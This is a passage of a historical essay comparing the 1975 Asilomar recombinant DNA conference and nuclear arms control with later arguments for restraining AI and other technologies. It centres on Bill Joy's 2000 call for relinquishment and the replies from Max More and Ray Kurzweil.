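# Asilomar and Nuclear Arms Control as Models for AI Restraint: How Early AI-Risk Writers Read Them

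## What happened at Asilomar in 1975, and how were nuclear weapons controlled?

International nuclear arms control and the 1975 Asilomar conference on gene splicing were both attempts to restrain a technology that people thought dangerous. In the 2000s and early 2010s, both became reference points for a small number of AI-risk writers, who had begun to treat advanced artificial intelligence as a possible cause of global catastrophe. Many of them worked at the Singularity Institute in California, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), or at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They worried most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. They asked whether anyone could halt or slow its development, as biologists had halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and whether governments could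 control it, as they partly controlled nuclear weapons. Most concluded that the answer to both questions was no.

A few terms recur in the argument. Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a technology, or a line of research, because it seems too dangerous. A moratorium is more limited, a temporary, agreed halt to a defined class of work. A dual-use technology is one whose civilian and dangerous uses rely on the same knowledge and equipment, so a country cannot easily give up the dangerous uses while keeping the civilian ones. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

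### A monkey virus and a telephone call

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells and study how they behaved there. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had contaminated early polio vaccine, and several million people had received it with no visible effect on cancer rates.

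Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, planned to do the reverse. According to Yi's reconstruction in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), she would put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them every time it divided. In June 1971 she described the plan to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg on 28 June. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) summarises the objection. SV40 can make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry tumour genes into people.

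Berg was annoyed at first, but he put the question to colleagues and friends and found that he could not rule out the danger. In a later interview, replayed in Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), he said he would have taken the risk himself but doubted his right to impose it on the people working around him. By the end of 1971 he had postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria.

Pollack called to object more than a year before Jackson, Symons and Berg (1972), in *Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA*, reported splicing a segment of viral and *E. coli* genes into SV40 DNA. Their hybrid molecule existed only in the test tube. The worry was about what might happen once it was inside a living cell, and Berg had already dropped the experiment that would have put it in one. Accounts often get the order of these events wrong. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar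 Conference*, a case study for MIRI, says Berg's group built the molecule before Pollack objected.

He organised a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence on tumour viruses and found no case in which a known virus had caused cancer in people. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

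### The technique gets easy

Berg's original method needed six enzymes, and Mertz doubted that any other laboratory in the world had all six. In 1972, a student of Herbert Boyer's at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at specific points. Mertz found that it leaves "sticky" ends, which will join to any other DNA cut the same way. The procedure now needed only two enzymes, and Mertz told Distillations that it had become something a bright high-school student might manage for a science project.

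Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another. Each plasmid gave resistance to a different antibiotic. Boyer and Cohen put the hybrid into *E. coli*, which copied it. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. Two younger researchers there asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, which *Science* published that September, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested that the Academy set up a study committee.

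The Academy gave the job to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. By then, other laboratories were asking Cohen for his plasmid, sometimes for experiments whose risks they had not considered. Norton Zinder, one of the six, reportedly said that if those present had any guts, they would tell people to stop.

### What the 1974 letter covered

They more or less did. In July 1974 eleven scientists, Boyer, Cohen and James Watson among them, signed an open letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

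- **Type 1** was the building of new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also took in new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2** was the linking of DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other self-copying DNA.

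The signatories asked colleagues to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop such experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The halt was therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg said the signatories never thought every experiment was dangerous and singled out certain types. The letter does not contain the word "moratorium". The zoologist Matthew Cobb told Distillations that the term came from debates over atomic weapons, where it was familiar. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961.

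The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they had no power to enforce their request. Some biologists resented it, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson wished in print that the signatories had been less pompous. Others went further than the letter asked. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent out a 16-page memorandum promising to drop Type 1 experiments he already had under way. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. However, nobody was inspecting laboratories, so that judgment rests on the absence of known breaches.

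### Four days in February

The promised meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, again at Asilomar. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) puts attendance at 150, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg settled the invitation list himself, and almost everyone on it was a molecular biologist. Grace notes that the organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate themselves alone and that the pause should last until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

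The participants also disagreed about the science. On the second day a panel on plasmids presented a long and cautious scheme of restrictions. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause without any such scheme, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anybody in the room believed the work carried no hazard. He then argued that researchers could work with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. This idea, called "biological containment", did much to help the meeting move forward. It would provide a second barrier, in addition to physical ones such as air locks and safety cabinets.

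On the third evening the lawyers explained negligence, strict liability and the likelihood that government would step in. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up drafting a statement. In the morning Brenner forced a vote on ending the pause and letting work proceed with appropriate safeguards, and the motion passed overwhelmingly. Shortly before lunch Berg put the whole provisional statement to a show of hands. Four or five people opposed it, among them Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

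The published statement, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), replaced the pause with four levels of containment. The greater the estimated risk of an experiment, the stronger the containment.

| Level | Experiments it suits | Physical precautions | Hosts and vectors (the organisms and carrier DNA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards are measurable and look slight, as with bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
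| Low risk | New combinations unlikely to make the recipient noticeably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones, with safer ones to follow |
| Moderate risk | A significant potential for disease or ecological damage, as with DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Only those with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
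| High risk | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested ones whose growth the laboratory can confine |

Some of these precautions were basic. Until then, many molecular biologists had sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, protected by a plug of cotton.

Berg and colleagues kept a few experiments off limits altogether: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products. They called all these assignments provisional and expected to revise them in either direction as knowledge grew.

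### From a statement to federal rules

The day after the conference closed, a new NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. After sixteen months of argument, Fredrickson, by then director of NIH, issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They bound NIH's own laboratories and its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. In announcing them, NIH acknowledged that they were stricter than Asilomar's terms (National Institutes of Health, 1976).

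Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that every permitted experiment received two grades. The physical grade ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security facility. The biological grade ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, to EK3. To qualify as EK2, a weakened strain and its carrier DNA had to be so fragile that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. An EK2 system that also passed tests in animals qualified as EK3. The list of forbidden experiments grew from Asilomar's three kinds to six, and now included releasing any recombinant organism into the environment, making plant diseases more virulent or wider in range, and giving microbes drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could undermine treatment.

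Because NIH paid for most of the research, it could enforce the rules by withholding money. The rules did not bind private companies, but most chose to comply. Yi mentions a breach by academics at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone insulin. Congress held long hearings in 1977 and considered bills ranging from laboratory licensing to a total moratorium. None became law, but several states and towns passed their own rules.

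NIH began loosening the guidelines at the end of 1978, when it revised them and adopted a formal procedure for changing them. One reason was better evidence about K-12. Speakers at Asilomar had already argued that it was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe, but the point was overlooked in the rush, and specialists did not dismiss the danger until a meeting at Falmouth in 1977. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a brief for Congress, describes the later steps. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. It cut requirements again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work from the guidelines. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, and a colleague proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17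 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, but in a much lighter form.

The moratorium proper had lasted seven months. The system of graded rules that replaced it still exists.

### The nuclear case: agreements among states

In June 1982 the NIH committee considered forbidding the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons, but decided that it did not need to because a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, already did. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compare the convention with Asilomar. Individual scientists organised the Asilomar conference because they were concerned about what their own future research might do by accident, whereas states negotiated the convention to stop one another from deliberately making weapons.

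Nuclear weapons were controlled through treaties. The physicists who built the bomb held no meeting like Asilomar during the war, and by the time control became a public question, the United States had destroyed two cities, so nobody needed persuading that the hazard was real. The task was to get rival governments to limit the weapons they had or wanted, and the materials used to make them.

The first serious design for nuclear control came from a group convened by the US State Department in January 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led its consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, started from the dual use of nuclear technology. A country that mines uranium, enriches it (raises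 the share of the isotope that splits readily) or makes plutonium in reactors has gone most of the way to a bomb, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants therefore rejected the obvious scheme, in which nations would promise not to build weapons and inspectors would watch their nuclear industries. They reasoned that inspectors could not reliably infer a country's intentions from activities that looked the same whether the purpose was peaceful or military, and that national rivalry would push every country closer to a bomb.

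Their alternative was to take the dangerous activities out of national hands. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and would own and run the enrichment plants and the plutonium-producing reactors. Nations could carry on with safer work, such as medical isotopes and small research reactors, under its licence. This would greatly simplify verification, because any enrichment plant run by a nation would be a violation, and its discovery would serve as a warning. The consultants also wanted the Authority's facilities spread among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would not gain a monopoly. Nuclear research would continue, and the Authority would do its own, even on explosives, to stay ahead of anyone who might cheat.

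Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the American position, took a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the Authority and added swift punishment for states that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first. The commission endorsed the main lines of the American plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union would accept neither the loss of its veto nor an American monopoly in the meantime. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

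The system governments eventually built looks much like the one Acheson and Lilienthal's group had rejected. It combined national nuclear industries with a promise not to make weapons and with inspections. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the agency most of its inspection work.

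The treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for these negotiations and does not require the five weapon states to open their own programmes to inspection.

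A government declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit, count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits, then compare what they find with the declaration. They look above all for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might need, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A government can defeat this method by hiding a whole facility, because all the material it declared will still be accounted for. Inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had done this. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states give inspectors more information and access to more places, but each government decides whether to sign one.

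The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no provisions for verification. Imperiale and Casadevall suggest this is partly because a biological weapons programme is harder to identify than a nuclear one. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only its members, and a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

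## What did Bill Joy propose in 2000, and which precedents did he use?

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) might lead to human extinction, and that people should give up the most dangerous parts of them. He was an unlikely person to call for less research, since he was the principal designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, reported that Joy meant his warning to recall Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

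Joy traced his unease to a conversation in the autumn of 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which included a passage about people depending on machines so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy then learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss the passage.

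Joy tried out part of the argument in October 1999, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In the printed text, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he observed that biological, chemical and nuclear weapons had often required large-scale activity, such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. He expected the powerful technologies of the next century to be small, portable and usable by small groups, and therefore much harder to control. In the talk he asked only for a discussion of what people wanted to become, and he did not call for giving anything up until the essay.

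### Self-replication and "knowledge-enabled mass destruction"

The essay's argument rests on two differences between the old weapons and the new technologies. The first is self-replication. A bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered virus or a tiny machine that can copy itself may keep spreading long after its maker has lost control of it. In Casey Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), Joy compared this to flu. A factory has to make bombs one at a time, but a flu virus makes more of itself in every person it infects, so the harm can far exceed the scale of the original act.

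The second difference is access. Building a nuclear weapon required raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments kept secret. Joy believed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither, and that knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought it would make the power to destroy available to individuals.

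Joy gave an example for each field. A molecular biologist might build a plague that kills selectively, as the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague* does. For nanotechnology, he used a scenario from Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made the field famous. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days, which enthusiasts called the "gray goo problem". For robotics, Joy expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for human-level intelligence. He thought it would then be only a small step to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

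Joy's argument fits the first two examples, the plague and the gray goo, better than the third, robots. The first two require somebody to make a mistake or intend harm. His fear about robots came largely from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who thought that superior machines would displace people much as placental mammals from North America had displaced the marsupials of South America. In Moravec's account, companies build better robots because customers want them, and people slowly lose the competition for land and energy without anyone misusing the technology. Keeping dangerous knowledge away from malicious individuals would not prevent that.

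Joy was inconsistent about whom he feared. In Salon's *Killjoy*, an interview from April 2000, he said that commercial companies did not worry him but "crazy people" did. The same year, he told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture that ended in a disaster nobody had foreseen. The two fears call for different remedies, because a government can license and inspect a few hundred companies but not everyone who owns a computer.

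### Why he rejected shields

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Some people had suggested that humanity spread into space before disaster struck, but he objected that most people would have to stay behind and that those who left would probably take the problem with them.

Drexler had proposed a defence, an active nanotechnological shield that would act as an immune system for the biosphere and hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking the biosphere. He also pointed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had argued that a local defence might stop all but a few per cent of missiles, but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Joy concluded that nobody could build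 shields against the new technologies in time, and that developing such shields would be at least as dangerous as going without them.

The more general reason he gave Walker was that a defence has to be perfect, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. No single measure can block all viruses, so a defender must stop each one, including those nobody has seen yet.

This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but it is weaker support for the claim that relinquishment is the only realistic choice. Joy did not hold relinquishment to the standard he set for shields. If one escaped replicator could destroy the biosphere, a ban must also be perfect, because a single laboratory that ignored it would be enough to cause the disaster.

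### What each precedent does in the argument

Joy used the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, as a warning about momentum. Its scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the weapon first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. When some physicists suggested stopping, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the United Nations should know about atomic weapons before it began its work. Joy found this reason strange and thought it more likely that the project continued because it had built up too much momentum, with the first test so close.

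Joy added that the physicists went ahead with the atomic bomb test although they had earlier worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Oppenheimer still arranged for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. Some scientists wanted to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. Joy quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said this did not happen because nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no.

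Joy treated the Baruch Plan as a lost chance to control nuclear weapons. He described the Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which the plan was based, as proposing a form of relinquishment by nations to an international agency. Like the historian Richard Rhodes, he thought that Baruch doomed the plan by adding conventional sanctions, and that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The opportunity vanished within a few years, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

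"Relinquishment" is a loose word for that scheme, because the work would have continued under a different owner. Joy's proposal for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was more drastic, since it would have limited everyone's pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's example of a success was the US decision to give up biological weapons, which he called a "shining example" of relinquishment. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would do this whatever other countries did. By Joy's account, the Americans realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others, including rogue states and terrorists, could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Joy hoped that nuclear weapons might be next, although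 he acknowledged that the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. He thought each success would help build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons is the closest of Joy's three precedents to what he needed. The reasoning behind it does not depend on trust between rivals, and it applies to the kind of technology he feared, one that is hard to invent and easy to copy. But the United States could easily spare germ weapons, since they had no commercial market and it kept its nuclear arsenal. Nixon also renounced only the weapons and continued research on defences against them. Research in the underlying biology continued without interruption, and within three years Berg's laboratory had spliced DNA from different organisms.

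Joy also left out that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, eight years before the essay appeared. Nixon's decision may still have made the United States safer by not adding American discoveries to the world's supply. But one country's restraint did not prevent the dangerous knowledge from coming into existence, and if knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction, it matters little which government produced it.

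### The precedent he did not use

Joy's name often comes up with Asilomar, but he did not mention the conference in either the *Wired* essay or the 1999 talk. The omission is odd, given that genetic engineering was one of the three technologies he discussed.

All three of Joy's historical cases concern weapons and the governments that wanted them. But the work he hoped to restrain was mostly civilian, and he expected scientists to do much of the restraining themselves. The biologists' 1974 pause was a closer parallel in both respects, though it might not have helped him much. The biologists meant it to be temporary, and they never considered any knowledge too dangerous to have. Their letter also specified which experiments it covered, whereas Joy never listed the "certain" technologies he wanted to relinquish.

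### How he thought relinquishment would work

Joy expected verification to be difficult but possible. He reasoned that it gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell apart from permitted work, so inspectors would need to see what laboratories and companies were doing, both at their sites and on their computer networks. He recognised that companies would resist revealing their secrets, and suggested that new forms of intellectual property protection might persuade them. He also expected people to object to the loss of privacy, and thought some loss was unavoidable.

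Joy proposed a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. This was a poor model, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no provisions for verification. When Joy wrote, governments had spent five years negotiating a protocol to add some, and the attempt collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which he also cited, would have been a better model, because its inspectors visit both military sites and commercial chemical plants.

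Besides inspection, Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath, and to have the courage to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He was responding to Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. In Joy's plan, the oath partly makes up for the weakness of inspection, because the people who work in a laboratory understand what it is doing, while an outside inspector may not.

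Joy modeled the discussion he wanted on Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists have met since 1957 to talk about arms control, especially of nuclear weapons. He regretted that the conferences began about 15 years too late, after the bomb had been built, and he proposed that the American Academy take up the new technologies as an extension of its Pugwash work. Pugwash can advise governments, but it has no power over anyone's research.

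Joy offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment itself, as Dixon (2000) noted at the time in *Manifest Technology*. At Harvard that May, Joy stopped short of proposing a body to oversee technology, according to The Harvard Crimson. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the progression he feared, Joy began to talk about Sun's efforts to be an ethical innovator, then admitted that he was trailing off. He also told Markoff (2000), who was reporting on the essay, that he doubted anyone could rein in such advances in the commercial world.

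### The differences he conceded

Joy did not pretend that the nuclear case matched his own. In the essay he conceded that the situation in 1945 had been simpler:

- Nuclear technology divided fairly well into commercial and military uses, while the new technologies did not.
- Atomic tests were hard to hide, and instruments could easily measure radioactivity.
- Governments could keep military research inside national laboratories such as Los Alamos, and keep the results secret for a time.
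- Uranium and plutonium need mining and refining, but anyone can copy an idea.
- The last step in proving the bomb was large and hard, whereas a breakthrough to self-replication could come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had.

Joy conceded more than he needed to in the first of these concessions. Acheson and Lilienthal's group had started from nearly the opposite premise, and governments have still limited the spread of nuclear weapons, largely by keeping track of the materials. So an overlap between civilian and dangerous uses does not by itself rule out control. The absence of any scarce material to track, Joy's fourth point, would be a more serious obstacle.

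In the Salon interview, Joy listed seven ways the new technologies differ from nuclear technology and said that all of them make regulation harder. He left most of the consequences unstated, but they are not hard to work out.

| Difference | Joy's explanation | Consequence for control |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Computing power grows so fast that things people think impossible soon happen | Laws and treaties take years to negotiate and may come too late |
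| Self-replication | One person can do very wide damage, as when attacks disabled major websites in February 2000 | Limits on quantity give little protection, because one copy can become many |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can call back a deadly organism after its release, whereas even a nuclear war would leave some life on Earth | Catching the culprit afterwards does not undo the harm |
| Commercial value | Companies develop the technology and expect enormous wealth from it | Governments do not own the work, and its owners have reason to resist limits |
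| Wide access | A designer needs only a fast personal computer, but few people could ever have a uranium or plutonium plant | Inspectors have no large plant or scarce material to watch |
| A blurred line between machines and life | Some nanomachines would reproduce, and genetic engineers treat cells as mechanisms | Unclear; Joy did not explain why this makes regulation harder |
| Unpredictability | So many fields advance at once that specific forecasts fail, as Dolly the cloned sheep showed | Regulators cannot easily write down in advance what to forbid |

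Some of these differences are weaker than others. Speed hardly separates the two cases, since physicists went from discovering nuclear fission to building a working bomb in less than seven years, and Joy's own account of the Manhattan Project is about things moving too fast. None of the seven differences concerns intelligence. The difference that mattered most to the AI-risk writers who came after Joy was that a machine, unlike a bomb, might outthink the people regulating it.

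### Does his remedy survive his own list?

Joy's argument for relinquishment nearly works if inventing a self-replicating technology takes a large, skilled effort but copying it is easy. The time to act is then before anyone has invented it, while few laboratories are capable of doing so. Stopping early matters more when a technology is self-replicating, irreversible and widely accessible, because there will be no second chance. Joy read the US decision to give up biological weapons this way. This reading also answers the obvious complaint that a terrorist would never take a scientist's oath, since terrorists could not copy tools that scientists had never produced.

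Two other entries on the list cause the trouble. An early stop requires somebody to know which lines of research lead to the danger, but Joy said nobody could predict this with any precision. It also requires the few capable laboratories to hold back, but he said most of them worked for companies that expected to make fortunes. Nixon faced neither problem, because he knew what a biological weapon was and the programme belonged to his own government.

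Joy's list therefore makes relinquishment seem more desirable but less likely. He seems to have recognized this himself. He told Salon that something would have to give, whether people's actions, the information or the tools. He suggested secret patents, which would let companies own a discovery without publishing it, but worried that enforcing a patent nobody could read would be like something out of Kafka. He thought the world was very far from acting, and hoped that luck would delay the breakthrough to self-replication. Kurzweil and others soon replied that giving up whole fields was neither possible nor desirable.

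### What he proposed later

Over the next six years Joy kept his warning but changed his remedy. In an interview with Reiss for *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said he stood by everything in the essay. He had since written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second was about what to do, but he was holding it back because his prescriptions did not satisfy him. He now said that scientific communities had to police themselves rather than be controlled by governments, and that "catastrophe" would make scientists accept limits.

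By 2006 he had become a venture capitalist. In his talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) said that regulating the problems away probably would not work. He wanted to limit access to certain information, a much narrower request than the one in *Wired*, and he and Kurzweil had written a newspaper article on the danger of publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus. He had also come to support a kind of shield, and his firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation, although he still denied that technology could solve the larger problem. He does not mention Asilomar in the talk or in these later interviews, even though he was by then discussing what biologists should publish.

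Joy's new policy idea, which he explained to Huang (2006) in *How much do we need to know?*, was to make companies buy insurance against the catastrophes their products might cause. Dangerous products would become expensive, and the most dangerous would disappear from the market without a regulator having to judge them. In the same interview, he said he did not believe humanity would become extinct this century.

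A footnote to the *Wired* essay contains an objection to this insurance scheme. Joy cited David Forrest, who had written on the regulation of nanotechnology. Forrest argued that if developers were legally liable for any harm they caused, none could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so nobody should develop the technology at all. The same problem applies to insurers. Premiums would discourage recklessness where the risk was an ordinary accident, as Joy intended, but no company could pay for the disasters that had prompted his essay. Compulsory insurance would therefore amount to a ban, which somebody would have to enforce. In 2000 Joy had concluded that only government regulation was left, and had called this "not a comforting thought".

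## How did technologists and futurists answer Joy?

Replies to Joy began to appear within weeks, mostly from people who worked on or wrote about the technologies he wanted to restrain. Some shared his fears but rejected his remedy, while others thought he was looking much too far ahead. They also cited Asilomar, which Joy had left out, as evidence that scientists could write rules for risky work and then continue it.

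### More: nuclear weapons spread anyway

The philosopher Max More answered Joy in May 2000. He had helped start a think tank for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and unethical.

More used the nuclear precedent to argue that relinquishment was unworkable. Governments failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though the weapons are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. The new technologies offered cures and wealth as well as military power, so More concluded that six billion people would never agree to do without them, and that nobody could prevent every company, government and hidden group from working on them.

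More was reasoning from an easier case to a harder one, so his argument required nuclear control to have failed. It had failed in that several more countries got the bomb, but fewer than ten had ever built one by the time he wrote. Jacobstein (2006), who also opposed a ban, wrote in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that international cooperation had been partly effective against atomic weapons, and that the raw materials for them were not widely available. Mature nanotechnology could build with carbon, which is everywhere. This argument is better than More's because it acknowledges the partial success and explains why it would not carry over. Joy had already conceded the point about materials, and his only substitute for tracking them was a sketchy plan for inspections.

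More based his ethical case on a comparison with Pascal's wager. Pascal held that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little and might bring an infinite reward. In More's view, Joy was making the same kind of bet, that a small sacrifice would protect against extinction. More argued that the sacrifice would not be small, because billions of people were ill or poor and the technologies might help them. He also argued that it would not protect anyone, because the chance of worldwide relinquishment was practically zero, and partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave dangerous abilities to everyone else. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they would have the best defences.

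Joy would answer with the lesson he drew from the American decision to give up biological weapons, that inventing an easily copied weapon makes the inventor less safe. More's policy makes sense if hostile groups can develop the most advanced technology on their own, and Joy's makes sense if they mostly copy it. The Soviet germ-weapons programme grew after the Americans had stopped theirs, which supports More where the rival is a large state. It is poor evidence about small groups, which Joy feared most.

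### Kurzweil: give up designs, not fields

Joy dated his unease to the day he met Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, but he rejected Joy's prescription.

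Kurzweil proposed relinquishing technology at a "fine-grained" level, which means giving up specific dangerous designs and continuing with the rest of the field. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to give up all technology. Giving up one whole field, such as nanotechnology, seemed more moderate, but Kurzweil thought it was also impossible. Miniaturisation throughout industry was leading to nanotechnology, so there was no single project that somebody could cancel.

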